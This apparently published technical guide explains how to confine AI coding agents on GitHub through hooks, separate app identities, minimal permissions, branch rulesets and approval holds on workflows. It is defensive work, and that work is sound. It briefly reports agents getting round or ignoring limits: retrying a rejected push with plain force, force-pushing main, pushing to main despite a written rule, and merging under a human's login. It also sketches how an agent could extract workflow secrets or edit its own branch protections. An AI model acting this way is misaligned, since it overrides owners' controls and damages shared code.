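Karakun's hook applies the same test to every push that rewrites history, whichever options the agent chooses. Without it, an agent can retry with plain `--force` after Git rejects `--force-with-lease`, as this one did. On `main`, the server's block on force pushes is simpler and stronger. The hook helps more on shared working branches that no server rule covers.

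### Installing the rule and leaving a way out

A local hook works only in clones where someone has installed it. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project that required every pull request to include a permit, a file stating the change's scope and risk and pointing to evidence that it worked. Agents opened pull requests without permits, so Meiklejohn expanded the written instructions. When that failed, the project added a pre-push hook, but someone had to run an installer in each clone. Agents had little reason to run it because installing a hook was not part of their assigned task.

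The hook also caused problems. At first it checked the files in the working folder instead of the commits in the push, so a permit could pass locally and fail on the server. A later version rewrote the evidence file during every push and then refused the push because a file had changed. Nobody could push until Meiklejohn fixed it. A team that depends on a hook should therefore test it with pushes that should succeed as well as ones that should fail, and should install the hook when setting up the machine.

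For a branch that several people share or that goes live automatically, the server rule should come first because it works on every machine and covers pushes from scripts. The hook suits a personal project whose owner still wants to push directly, and it is the stronger local option for a private repository on GitHub's free plan, where branch protection isn't available. A command filter is worth adding because it can block a mistaken command early and show the agent the reason. Anthropic says an organisation can deploy Claude Code's filter settings centrally so that individual developers can't override them. The instruction file can then direct the agent to stop and report any refusal.

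Emergencies need a plan too, because a strict rule can delay a repair. Meiklejohn's app went blank during a live concert that its users were following. A fix through a pull request would have taken about ten minutes to pass the permit check and the tests, so Meiklejohn rolled back three deployments on Railway, the hosting service. A rollback restores a working site without a push to `main`, and the code fix can then go through a pull request. An owner can include rollbacks in the agent's instructions and decide in advance whether the agent may perform them or must ask a person to do so.

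## Giving the agent its own account and limited permissions

Server rules apply to accounts, so an owner who wants to restrict an agent but not its developer has to give the agent its own account.

### What goes wrong with a shared login

Ines, the online shop's administrator, wants to be able to merge an urgent repair when Tom is away, but she doesn't want the agent to merge anything without a review. If the agent uses her login, no setting gives her both. Putting her account on the bypass list lets the agent skip review too, and taking it off blocks her urgent repair as well as the agent's unreviewed merges.

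Solmaz (2026), in *GitHub needs first-class support for working with agents*, gives the agent its own account or app with write access, requires a pull request with one review, and puts only the human on the bypass list, so the human can merge without a review but the agent can't.

The same recipe calls for running the agent on a separate machine, such as an old laptop. The separate account achieves little without this step. If the agent works on Ines's computer, where GitHub's command-line tool is logged in as Ines, it can still merge or approve pull requests in her name, as an agent did through the technical lead's account at Bashi AI.

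SecurityV0's *GitHub Bot Identity* (2026) describes a team whose agents all posted under one person's login. To find out which agent had written something, the team had to compare timestamps with the agents' own logs. The team considered registering a separate identity for each agent. That would show which agent wrote what, but it would also let agents formally approve each other's pull requests, which they can't do with a shared login because GitHub treats them all as the author.

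A limited token on the developer's own login only partly restricts the agent. GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained personal access tokens because the older "classic" kind can reach every repository and organisation that its owner can. A fine-grained token grants only chosen permissions on chosen repositories. Ines could give the agent one that can't edit the branch rules. But GitHub would still treat the agent's pushes as hers, so they could bypass the rules as long as she is on the bypass list.

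### Four identities to choose from

An agent can use the developer's login, a machine account, an app installation or the token that a workflow receives. Only the developer's login needs no setup.

A machine account is an ordinary user account used for automation. GitHub intends user accounts for humans but allows this use, and it attributes everything the account does to the account's username. The owner gives the account a role, as they would a colleague. The account takes up a seat on a paid plan, and someone has to look after its password and replace its tokens.

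A GitHub App gives a program its own identity. The owner registers it, chooses its permissions and installs it on selected repositories. According to GitHub, the app starts with no permissions, and if its developer later requests more, the installation keeps its existing permissions until the account owner approves the change. The app's actions appear under a name ending in `[bot]`, and it needs no paid seat.

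An app can use two kinds of token. An installation token gives the agent its own identity, and its access depends only on the app's permissions. A user access token works only where both the app and a particular person have permission, but it acts on that person's behalf, which brings back part of the shared-login problem.

Aprovan Labs' *Create an installation access token for an app* explains that an installation token expires after one hour and that the program requesting it can limit it to named repositories. The short lifetime helps only if the agent can't reach the app's private key, because whoever holds the key can create new tokens indefinitely. CNOE's *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (2026), a guide to an open-source agent, calls for storing the key in a secrets manager in production. OneCLI makes a gateway that keeps both the key and the tokens away from the agent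 by holding the key itself and adding a token to each request that passes through.

A workflow token suits an agent that runs inside a workflow instead of on a laptop. GitHub creates one, called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for each job and limits it to the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job ends, after at most six hours on GitHub's machines or 24 hours on the team's own. A `permissions` entry in the workflow file controls what the token may do. The newsletter Main Branch reports that Copilot's command-line tool can now run in a workflow with this token, so the team no longer has to store a personal token.

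Every workflow in the repository acts under the same name, `github-actions[bot]`, so a branch rule can't treat the agent's job differently from the job that publishes releases. Until June 2026, workflows did not run on pull requests opened under this name, so a team could accidentally merge one without testing it. They now run once a person with write access approves, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026).

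| | Developer's login | Machine account | App installation | Workflow token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Name in the records** | The developer's | Its own | The app's, with `[bot]` | `github-actions[bot]` for every workflow |
| **What the owner can withhold** | Little, unless the agent has only a fine-grained token | Higher roles, and more with a fine-grained token | Any permission or repository | Permissions, through the workflow file |
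| **How long the credential lasts** | Until it expires or somebody revokes it | Until it expires or somebody revokes it | One hour per token, but the key lasts until somebody replaces it | Until the job ends, at most 6 or 24 hours |
| **Cost of running it** | None | A paid seat on a paid plan, and a login to look after | No seat, but a key to guard and tokens to renew | No set-up, but it works only inside a workflow |

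For an agent that works outside workflows, I would choose the app because its permissions can be limited most precisely and a leaked token stops working within an hour. A machine account is a reasonable second choice for software that accepts only a username and a personal token.

### Permissions that GitHub does not separate

An agent that writes code needs to push a branch and open a pull request. GitHub has no permission for exactly that.

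Pushing code and merging a pull request through GitHub's API both require write access to "Contents". Opening a pull request requires write access to "Pull requests". Submitting a review, including an approval, requires the same permission, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*. An agent that can push code and open pull requests can therefore also merge pull requests and approve other people's.

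An agent with write access to "Contents" but no "Pull requests" permission can't open or approve pull requests, but it can still merge one that somebody else opened. An agent with the "Pull requests" permission but read-only "Contents" can't merge or push. CNOE's agent has this second combination, which suits handling issues and pull requests but not writing code.

A strict owner could let the agent push its branch and have a person open the pull request. The agent then doesn't need the "Pull requests" permission, and without it can't approve anything. If Tom opens the pull request, GitHub treats him as the author, so Ines has to approve it.

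A machine account with the write role has more powers that are easy to overlook. Several of them weaken the rules on `main`:

- It can dismiss a review that asks for changes and so clear the way to a merge. Main Branch reports that a ruleset can now name the people, teams or apps allowed to do this.
- It can edit workflows, and create, replace or delete the secrets they use.
- It can dismiss alerts about passwords in its own commits, so if those alerts are blocking a merge, the agent that leaked the password could remove the block.

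An app gets these powers only if the owner grants the matching permissions. A fine-grained token can limit a machine account in much the same way, as long as the agent doesn't also have the account's password.

GitHub has no "contribute" role between read and write, though one would suit a coding agent well. The "triage" role lies between them, but it allows managing issues and pull requests without pushing. Custom roles, which require GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan, don't fill the gap because an owner builds them by adding permissions to a standard role. The example in GitHub's *Add repository permissions to custom organization roles* (2024) starts from "write" and adds three permissions.

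The closest substitute is a fork, a copy of the repository under another account. A machine account with only the read role can push to its own fork and open a pull request from there. It can't push to the original or merge anything, and its approval doesn't satisfy a review requirement. Outside contributors to public projects already work this way. For a private repository, the owner has to allow forking. GitHub also denies privileged access to workflows started from forks, so tests that need secrets may fail.

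GitHub (2022) recognised that a user could use a workflow's token to approve a change nobody else had read, and added a setting that stops such approvals from counting towards the required number. At the time, they still counted by default, to avoid breaking existing workflows. An owner whose agent can edit workflows should make sure that these approvals don't count.

### When the push list blocks automatic merging

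Separate identities can also get in the way of automation that the team wants. Suppose that the shop uses classic branch protection and lists only Ines and Tom as allowed to push to `main`. The shop also uses Dependabot, GitHub's bot that proposes updates to the outside libraries a project depends on, and Ines wants small updates to merge without her:

1. Dependabot opens a pull request for a new version of a library.
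2. A workflow starts with write access to contents and pull requests, and approves the update.
3. The tests pass, and the workflow tries to merge.
4. The server refuses, because merging counts as pushing and the workflow's identity isn't on the list.

Claerhout described this failure in 2026. The owner can't fix it by adding the workflow's identity to the list, which accepts only users, teams and installed apps with write access. An answer in the older forum thread *How to let actions-user to push to the repo* explains that the owner can't select the Actions bot. A reply to zebraflesh in *GitHub-native Dependabot can't merge to protect branch* points out that the built-in version of Dependabot has no user account to put on the list.

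If Ines deleted the list, the updates would merge, but the coding agent's pull requests could also merge without a person merging them. The forum answer suggests storing a personal access token from a user with write access and using it in the workflow. This works if that user is on the list, but a classic token would give the workflow access to everything that user can reach.

GOV.UK, the British government's website, took this approach more carefully with a machine account. According to *Access Token Scope* (2023), the account's token could read workflow runs and metadata, and write to pull requests and contents, in every repository the organisation owned. That reach made the repository holding the token sensitive. *Limited team access* describes the risk that a developer might push a branch with code to extract the token, then use it to merge malicious code into live applications. GOV.UK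 therefore cut its general developer group to read access on that repository.

A coding agent with permission to edit workflows could extract a stored token in the same way, whether by mistake or because someone had planted instructions in a file it read.

The better remedy is a second app that only merges routine updates. In *GitHub Events not being triggered for auto-merged Dependabot PRs*, Black Marble used an app with write access to contents and pull requests and read access to metadata. Ines would install hers only on the shop's repository and add it to the push list, which GitHub (2019) allows for apps with write access to contents. The workflow then exchanges the app's key for a one-hour token. GitHub's ready-made step for this, described in Ecosyste.ms' *create-github-app-token*, reads the key from the repository's secrets. If Dependabot triggers the workflow, the key must be stored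 in Dependabot's separate set of secrets.

The app also fixes the problem in Black Marble's title. A deployment that should follow a merge may never run if the merge uses the workflow token, because merging with that token doesn't start other workflows. Using the app's token for the merge can start the deployment.

Being on the push list gives an app less freedom than a bypass, because GitHub still applies the other branch rules to it. With rulesets, the owner can get a similar result by splitting up the rules. Findy Network's *Managing GitHub Branch Protections* (2024) puts the blocks on force pushes and deletion in one ruleset with an empty bypass list, so they apply to everyone, while separate rules let a release bot push version updates straight to `main`. An app that merges pull requests needs less access than that bot, so the "for pull requests only" bypass setting is enough.

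The merging workflow must also stay limited to routine updates. The sample in GitHub's *Automate Dependabot with Actions* runs only if Dependabot opened the pull request. If someone removes that condition, the same workflow can merge the coding agent's changes. The coding agent must not have the merging app's key. If updates are rare, it is simplest for Ines or Tom to merge them manually.

### A minimum set for an agent that never merges

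With an app, the agent needs three permissions to write code and propose it. *Fine-grained repository permissions* lists 36 that a token can have for a repository, so most of them can be left out.

| Permission | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Read | GitHub selects it automatically |
| Contents | Read and write | To push branches |
| Pull requests | Read and write | To open pull requests and answer comments |
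| Actions | Read, if needed | To see why a test failed |
| Issues | Read, if needed | To read the task |
| Checks and commit statuses | No write access | So that the agent can't report a pass for a test that never ran |
| Workflows | None | So that the agent can't change the workflow files |
| Secrets | None | So that the agent can't replace the keys that workflows use |
| Administration | None | So that the agent can't change the rules |

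The owner should install the app only on the repositories where the agent works, as in ArlynLabs' *GitHub AI agent contributions*. Withholding the "Workflows" permission stops the agent from changing files in `.github/workflows`, but the agent can still edit a test script that a workflow runs, so any workflow with secrets needs its own protection.

These permissions still allow merging, so a branch rule has to block it. With classic protection, the owner leaves the agent off the list of accounts allowed to push. In the two-person shop, Ines can add a second ruleset for `main` that contains only "restrict updates", and put herself and Tom on its bypass list "for pull requests only". The agent then can't merge even an approved pull request. Ines and Tom can, but the first ruleset still requires the approval and a passing shipping-fee test.

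The agent can still approve pull requests, which matters most when a person or another agent opens them. An owner can require approval from named code owners so that the agent's approval isn't enough.

**No credential that an agent can reach should be able to change the protection settings.** GitHub's "Administration" permission covers a repository's rules, access list and deletion. If the server refused an agent's merge, an agent with write access to this permission could add its own app to the push list, merge, and then remove the app. For agents that need to create repositories, GitHub has a narrower "Repository creation" permission for apps. The prohibition also covers an administrator's login left on the agent's machine and any personal token that can edit rules.

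The owner can test the set-up before the agent starts work by using the agent's token on a test repository with the same settings. The owner tries to merge an approved pull request and then to edit a branch rule. GitHub should refuse both, and the second attempt should return error 403, which indicates insufficient permission.

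## Confining the agent to its own branches

The rules and permissions described so far keep the agent out of `main`, but not out of other branches, such as Tom's `fix-shipping-fee` branch in the online shop. GitHub's "Contents" permission covers the whole repository, so an owner can't use it to limit an agent to certain branches. GitHub limits its own agent, Copilot cloud agent, to one branch at a time. For other agents, the owner can set a similar limit with a ruleset.

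### Where Copilot cloud agent can push

GitHub has loosened this limit since the agent's public preview, and descriptions of the old version are still online.

In June 2025, the agent could create and push to only branches whose names began with `copilot/`, according to GitHub's *Using Copilot coding agent effectively in your organization*. It proposed changes as draft pull requests, which GitHub won't merge until somebody marks them as ready for review. The agent couldn't do that, and it couldn't approve or merge pull requests, so every merge needed a person.

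The changes later that year did not affect the branch limit. In July, GitHub let people choose a task's starting branch, according to its *Agents page* (2025). If Tom chose `fix-shipping-fee`, Copilot would create its own branch from it and open a pull request back into `fix-shipping-fee` instead of `main`. In August, GitHub stopped the agent from acting on review comments unless someone with write access mentions `@copilot`, according to *Copilot coding agent* (GitHub, 2025).

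In October, GitHub (2025) extended the `@copilot` command to pull requests that people had opened. Copilot put its changes in a second pull request on top of the first, and the original branch didn't change until somebody merged those changes.

Since 24 March 2026, Copilot has instead pushed its changes directly to the existing pull request's branch, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026). Users who want a second pull request have to ask for one in the comment. At launch, the feature did not work on pull requests from forks. Two days later, GitHub's *Ask @copilot to resolve merge conflicts on pull requests* (2026) described using the same command to resolve merge conflicts.

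A comment on Tom's pull request can now put an agent's commits on his branch before he has read them. Tom or any colleague with write access can post that comment. This is another reason to have GitHub cancel approvals when the diff changes.

The change also affects long-lived branches. If a team tests its releases on a `staging` branch and opens a pull request from `staging` into `main`, mentioning `@copilot` in that pull request gives the agent write access to `staging`. An owner who wants to keep the agent out needs a rule on that branch too.

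At the end of March, GitHub also let the agent work on a branch without opening a pull request. According to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), a person can read the full diff, ask for more changes and create the pull request when ready. Whether the agent creates a pull request automatically depends on where the task starts. Microsoft's training material says it doesn't, but GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, as of June 2026, says that tasks from Slack, Jira and similar services can only produce a pull request directly.

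As of July 2026, GitHub's *Application card*, which describes Copilot's agents and their safeguards, states that the agent can push to only one branch. If someone calls it with `@copilot` on an existing pull request, it pushes to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, it pushes to a new `copilot/` branch. According to GitHub's guidance for enterprises, the agent can't push to a default branch or merge pull requests, and it is "subject to rulesets just like human developers".

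Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* still gives the older rule that the agent can push only to `copilot/` branches. An owner who relied on it would wrongly assume that Copilot can't push to Tom's branch.

According to *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot coding agent*, a copy of GitHub's page from about April 2026, the agent is also limited to "simple push operations" and can't run `git push` or other git commands directly. GitHub doesn't define a simple push there, but a force push is an option of `git push`, which the agent can't run, so Tom's earlier commits should stay in the branch's history. After the March changes, the agent still couldn't mark its pull requests as ready, approve them or merge them, according to the same page.

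Copilot sometimes needs an exemption from other rules. For example, GitHub says that a rule accepting commits only from certain authors can stop Copilot from creating or updating pull requests. The agent has signed every commit since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), so an owner who put Copilot on a bypass list only because of a signature rule can now take it off.

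### Building the same limit for another agent

A GitHub ruleset applies to everyone except the accounts on its bypass list, so an owner can't write a rule that restricts only the agent. The owner has to restrict all branches except the agent's and add the human contributors to the bypass list.

The shop's agent has its own app, and Ines wants it to work only on branches that begin with `agent/`. She creates a new ruleset with these settings:

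- **Status:** active.
- **Target:** all branches, with `agent/**/*` excluded.
- **Restrict creations, restrict updates and restrict deletions:** all on.
- **Block force pushes:** on, as it is by default.
- **Bypass list:** a team that contains only Ines and Tom, set to "exempt".

Under GitHub's three "restrict" rules, only accounts with a bypass right can create, push to or delete a matching branch. The agent has no bypass right, so it can do none of these things outside `agent/`. The ruleset doesn't apply inside `agent/`, so the agent can create, rewrite and delete branches there. The block on force pushes adds little, because a force push is an update and the rules already restrict updates.

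Ines needs the double asterisk in the exclusion pattern because `agent/*` would exclude `agent/shipping-fee` but not `agent/shop/shipping-fee`. That mistake would be harmless, since the server would only refuse some of the agent's legitimate pushes. An exclusion that is too broad is worse. If Ines excluded `*agent*`, the agent could also push to Tom's branch `fix-user-agent`.

If an owner adds GitHub's "write" role to a ruleset's bypass list to cover every developer, the ruleset also exempts the agent if it uses a machine account with that role. Adding a team of people instead avoids this, but GitHub doesn't allow secret teams on a bypass list. A repository that belongs to a personal account has no teams, so its owner has to add people by name.

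The "exempt" bypass type suits this ruleset because it skips the rules silently, and these rules were never meant for Ines and Tom. "For pull requests only" would make Tom open a pull request for every change to his own working branch. "Always allow" would let him push, but GitHub treats an ordinary bypass as an emergency measure and records it prominently. With both developers pushing all day, the few records that deserve attention would be hard to find. GitHub introduced "exempt" in 2025 for roles, teams and apps, and added individual users to bypass lists later, so an owner who lists people by name should check whether the type is available for them.

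The ruleset also restricts every other account that isn't on the bypass list. A new colleague can't push outside `agent/` until Ines adds them to the team, which is inconvenient but safe. Dependabot can't create its update branches unless Ines adds it to the list, which GitHub allows. Any separate app the shop uses to merge routine updates also needs to be on the list, because a merge updates `main`. A workflow that publishes documentation by pushing to its own branch would also fail unless Ines excluded that branch or had the workflow push through an app on the list.

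If the shop also uses Copilot cloud agent, Ines can add it to this ruleset's bypass list, but then only GitHub's built-in limit would confine it to one branch. Alternatively, she can leave Copilot off the list and exclude `copilot/**/*` from the ruleset's target. Copilot could then create its own branches, but the server should refuse its pushes to Tom's pull request branch, which would restore much the same protection as before March 2026. This needs testing first, because GitHub warns that a rule Copilot can't comply with may block the agent altogether. The exclusion also removes the ruleset's protection from `copilot/` branches, so the shop's other agent could push to them.

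### Keeping the branch limit apart from the review rule

A bypass right applies to every rule in a ruleset. If Ines added the approval requirement to her new ruleset, exempting herself and Tom from the branch limit would also exempt them from review. They could then push straight to `main`, unless another ruleset stopped them.

If Ines keeps the two rulesets separate, GitHub applies both to `main`, each with its own bypass list. The first ruleset still applies to everyone because its bypass list is empty. The new ruleset also stops the agent from updating `main`, including by merging an approved pull request. This makes the ruleset that contained only "restrict updates" for `main` redundant, so she can delete it.

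The table shows what happens with both rulesets active. Tom has a working branch called `fix-shipping-fee`.

| Action | The agent | Ines or Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Push to `agent/shipping-fee` | Accepted | Accepted |
| Create a branch called `new-fee` | Refused | Accepted |
| Force-push to `fix-shipping-fee` | Refused | Accepted |
| Delete `fix-shipping-fee` | Refused | Accepted |
| Merge one `agent/` branch into another | Accepted | Accepted |
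| Merge an `agent/` branch into `fix-shipping-fee` | Refused | Accepted |
| Push directly to `main` | Refused | Refused |
| Merge an approved pull request with a passing test into `main` | Refused | Accepted |

Ines can check the pattern without pushing anything. GitHub's "Get rules for a branch" API request returns the active rules for a branch name even if no such branch exists (GitHub). She should run it for `main`, `fix-shipping-fee`, `agent/shipping-fee` and `agent/shop/shipping-fee`. The three "restrict" rules should appear for the first two names but not the others. The response omits disabled rulesets, so the check would also reveal a ruleset she forgot to switch on.

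The request shows which rules cover a branch, but it would not reveal a mistake in the bypass list. To check for one, Ines needs to push with the agent's credentials, first to a new branch inside `agent/` and then to a new branch outside it. The server should accept the first push and refuse the second.

### Limits in other agents

Many agents create a branch with a recognisable prefix for each task. The prefix alone doesn't show whether the service would reject pushes to branches without it or whether the agent just tends to use it.

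GitHub's limits on Copilot cloud agent don't apply to every Copilot product. The *Application card* also covers Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal on the developer's machine. For the CLI, it lists permission prompts and a restriction to the current folder as protections, but no limit on branches. People who use the CLI's autopilot mode typically grant it full permissions, so nobody sees a prompt before a push. The Copilot desktop app, which builds on the CLI, can run sessions in separate working folders or cloud sandboxes, and it lets the user enable "agent merge". An owner who has read that Copilot can't merge pull requests therefore needs to know which Copilot product the team uses.

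| Agent | Limit on branches | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | One branch at a time | GitHub's service |
| Copilot CLI | None among the protections GitHub lists | The user, when a permission prompt appears |
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | Whatever the developer sets up | A local hook or server rule, otherwise only the agent's habits |
| Gemini CLI | None in zeroasterisk's case | Nothing, and the agent force-pushed `main` |

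A habit can fail under pressure, as it did in Karakun's emergency trials, where Claude Code sometimes pushed to `main` despite a written rule.

Claude Code on the web, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules also run on their vendors' servers. Teams can assign tasks on GitHub to Claude and Codex as well as to Copilot, but GitHub advises enterprises to keep third-party agents disabled until they have reviewed them (GitHub). As part of that review, an owner can ask the agent to push to a branch with an unusual name in a test repository. If the agent tries and the service rejects the push, the service enforces a limit. If the agent declines to try, the test shows only how it responded to that prompt, and it might respond differently to another.

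A ruleset lets the repository owner restrict where an agent can push without relying on the agent's maker. It works only if the agent pushes under its own identity. If a hosted agent pushes as a user who is exempt from the ruleset, the server exempts the agent too.

### What the limit stops and what it leaves open

The ruleset stops the agent from overwriting or deleting `main` or a colleague's branch, whatever its reason for trying. For example, if someone vaguely tells the agent to clear out "the old branches" and it tries to delete a colleague's, the server rejects the deletion.

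**Sessions that share an identity can still overwrite each other.** GitHub gives Copilot cloud agent one branch for each task, whereas Ines's ruleset confines an account to a group of branches. If two sessions use the same app, one can force-push over the other's work inside `agent/`. Ines could add a ruleset for `agent/**/*` that blocks force pushes and has an empty bypass list. The agent would then need to update its branches by merging instead of rebasing, which makes the history untidier but keeps every commit.

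**Bad code can still arrive in a pull request.** An agent that pushes code with the wrong shipping fee to an `agent/` branch breaks no branch rule. GitHub calls even Copilot's built-in protections a baseline, "not sufficient on their own", and advises putting agents' pull requests through the same tests, security scans and reviews as everyone else's.

Files that instruct the agent, such as `AGENTS.md`, deserve more protection than ordinary code because every later session may follow a change once it is merged. GitHub recommends requiring approval from named code owners for such files.

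A push ruleset can also keep certain changes out of the agent's own branches. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) gives an example that blocks changes to any file in `.github/workflows`, except from one role on its bypass list, and suggests locking deployment scripts the same way. The shop could use such a ruleset because its repository is private and on the Team plan. As with the branch limit, the agent must not have the exempt role.

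**People and agents can merge working branches without a review.** No rule on these branches requires an approval, so the agent can merge one `agent/` branch into another, and Tom can merge an `agent/` branch into `fix-shipping-fee`. When he later opens a pull request into `main`, GitHub shows him as its author, even if the agent wrote most of the code. The commits still show the agent's name if it committed under its own identity. Copilot's commits also list the person who started the task as co-author and link to the session's log.

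Since July 2025, GitHub has let users choose the branch Copilot starts from. This makes such merges more likely, because Copilot's pull request then targets a working branch that may have no rules. Copilot can't merge it, but Tom can without a second person. Requiring an approval on every working branch would prevent this, but each small step would then need a review. For a team as small as the shop's, one thorough review at `main` is more practical, as long as the reviewer reads the whole combined diff, including any parts that somebody approved in an earlier pull request.

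**A push to an `agent/` branch can still start a workflow or a preview deployment.** Branch rules control only whether the server accepts the push, so a workflow with access to secrets needs separate protection.

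## Holding automated workflows until a person approves them

A team runs workflows on an agent's branch to see whether the change passes its tests, but those tests run the agent's code before anyone has read it.

### What a test run can reach

Suppose one of the online shop's workflows runs the shipping-fee test and then publishes a preview of the website using the hosting account key, which Ines has stored as a repository secret. Both steps run files from the agent's branch, so if the agent rewrites the publishing script and gets one setting wrong, the preview could replace the live shop before anyone has seen the diff.

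An agent may also be able to change the workflow itself, because a run normally follows the workflow file in the commit that started it (GitHub, 2026). A branch can therefore contain both new code and new instructions for running it.

According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, anyone with write access can edit a workflow file to raise the workflow token's permissions, up to those of a person with the write role. An agent that can edit workflows can therefore gain permissions that the owner withheld from its own token.

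GitHub gives test runs from forks no secrets and only read access to the repository. These limits don't apply to runs from branches inside the repository, where most coding agents push. GitHub also hides secrets that appear in a run's log, but warns that this is not a true security boundary.

Copilot cloud agent's own session is less exposed than the workflows it triggers. According to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, the session receives only the secrets an administrator has stored under "Agents" and can't read those stored for workflows.

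In late February 2026, an automated bot exploited misconfigured workflows in public repositories and compromised five of the seven it targeted, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects*.

### How GitHub holds Copilot's workflows

By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, even though Copilot pushes to branches inside the repository. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes the procedure:

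1. Copilot pushes commits to a pull request. The server accepts them, but the workflows don't start.
2. An "Approve and run workflows" button appears in the pull request's merge box.
3. A person with write access reads the diff and decides whether it is safe to run. GitHub asks for particular care with changes to the workflow files in `.github/workflows/`.
4. The person presses the button, and the workflows run with their usual secrets and permissions.
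5. If Copilot pushes again, the workflows wait again.

In step 3, Tom only has to check what the run will execute, which includes test scripts, build settings and newly added libraries as well as the workflow files. He can leave the question of whether the new shipping fee is right for the code review. If the diff changes only the fee calculation, checking the run might take a minute. If it also changes a workflow's permissions, he should find out why before approving the run.

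The hold dates from the agent's public preview in 2025. GitHub says it also covers pull requests from automations, which are Copilot tasks that start without a person requesting each one. Under the procedure for outside contributors, GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days.

A waiting test blocks the merge only if it is a required check.

### Pushes that the hold does not cover

Whether GitHub holds a workflow depends on who pushed. In June 2026, GitHub extended the hold to pull requests opened by `github-actions[bot]`, but pushes from the shop's other agent, which has its own app, still start workflows immediately. A colleague's push to a Copilot branch may also start them immediately. If Tom pushes a small correction there, he should assume the workflows will run on Copilot's unread commits as well as his own.

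The hold also covers only GitHub's own workflows, not builds that a hosting service starts. It would therefore not have prevented the accidental production deployment that Karakun reported in August 2026, which also involved a different agent.

For other agents, an owner can use the workflow controls that GitHub began previewing in June 2026. By default, everyone with write access can trigger workflows. The new rules let an administrator choose which people, roles and apps can trigger them, and which events can start a run. Ines could leave the agent's app off the list, and she can try the rule in "evaluate" mode first.

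GitHub blocks the run instead of holding it for approval, though, and its announcement mentions no button for letting a blocked run continue. Tom or Ines would have to start the tests another way, such as by triggering the workflow manually on the agent's branch.

Since July 2026, GitHub has also protected public repositories by automatically holding runs it identifies as potentially malicious until someone with write access approves them in an authenticated web session (GitHub, 2026). An agent that has only a token can't give that approval. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026), GitHub introduced the measure because attackers had used stolen credentials to push harmful workflows, and it has not disclosed what triggers a hold or how often it expects false alarms. Owners can't count on this safeguard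 to catch an agent's honest mistake, and it doesn't cover private repositories like the shop's.

### The setting that skips approval

On 13 March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets Copilot's workflows run without a person's approval. GitHub added it because the hold "slows down the feedback loop" for checking Copilot's work and learning whether the tests pass, according to its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. A repository still keeps the hold unless an administrator turns it off.

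Only a repository administrator can change the "Require approval for workflow runs" setting, which is on the "Cloud agent" page of the repository's Copilot settings. GitHub warns there that skipping approval may allow unreviewed code written by Copilot to gain write access to the repository or reach the secrets its workflows use.

GitHub describes a single approval setting that covers every workflow in the repository. If Ines turned it off to get test results faster, the workflow that publishes the preview would also run without approval.

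No published case shows the Copilot hold preventing damage. This is weak evidence against the hold, because a team that spots a dangerous workflow change and doesn't run it has little reason to publish that. The reason to keep the hold is to protect what a workflow run can access, which is much less in a repository whose workflows have no secrets and a read-only token.

### What the waiting costs

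These invented numbers show how the delay adds up. Suppose Copilot needs five attempts to fix the shipping fee and the test takes 6 minutes. After each push, Tom takes 25 minutes to notice the request, read the diff and press the button, including 3 minutes of reading. The table leaves out the time Copilot spends writing code because it is the same in every case.

| | Workflows run at once | Every push waits for Tom | Copilot tests in its own session and pushes once |
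|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent running tests | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Time spent waiting for Tom | None | 125 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Total delay | 30 minutes | 155 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Tom's reading time before the tests | None | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |

In the second column, the hold makes the job about five times slower, although Tom spends only 15 minutes on it. Most of the delay occurs because Copilot's requests arrive while he is doing something else. If the last push arrives at six in the evening and Tom starts work at nine, that push alone waits 15 hours.

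The last column shows how to reduce the delay while keeping the hold. Copilot can build and test code in its own session, which has no access to the workflows' secrets. It runs the test five times and pushes the version that passes, and the workflow then runs the test once more as the official check. This doesn't work for tests that need a service or machine the session can't reach.

Frequent requests also make approval a weaker safeguard. With ten such pull requests a day, Tom would face 50 approval requests and would probably start approving them without reading. TechRepublic advises maintainers to escalate unclear cases instead of approving them to clear the queue, which is easier with three requests a day than with 50.

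### Running the tests at once and holding the deployment

The shop can avoid most of this trade-off by separating the two jobs and holding only publishing for a person's approval, because publishing needs the hosting key. The shipping-fee test needs no secrets, so it can run on every push.

GitHub handles the second task with an environment, a named deployment target such as `production` that has its own secrets and conditions. A job can use those secrets only if it names the environment in its workflow file. If the environment has required reviewers, the job waits and can't access the secrets until one reviewer approves, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*.

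The owner can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and one approval is enough. Reviewers need only read access to the repository, so the owner should make sure that no agent's account is in a listed team. Another option prevents the person who started a deployment from approving it.

When a job is waiting, the reviewer opens the run, selects the environment and chooses "Approve and deploy" or "Reject". A rejection makes the workflow fail. By default, administrators can force waiting jobs to continue, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, so the owner should turn that off if an agent might ever have an administrator's login.

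The shop can't use required reviewers, however, because its repository is private and on the Team plan.

| Environment feature | Public repository | Private, Free plan | Private, Team plan | Private, Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate secrets | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on which branches can deploy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Required reviewers | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The branch limit gives Ines nearly the same protection. If only `main` can deploy to `production`, a job on an agent's branch can't get the hosting key, whatever its workflow file contains. Code reaches `main` only through an approved pull request, so that approval replaces the missing deployment reviewer's. The shop does lose the chance to pause between merging and deploying, though.

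Ines would set it up like this:

- **Test workflow:** runs on every pull request, with a token that can only read the repository's contents and no secrets.
- **Deployment workflow:** runs on pushes to `main` and names the `production` environment.
- **`production` environment:** holds the hosting key and accepts deployments only from `main`.
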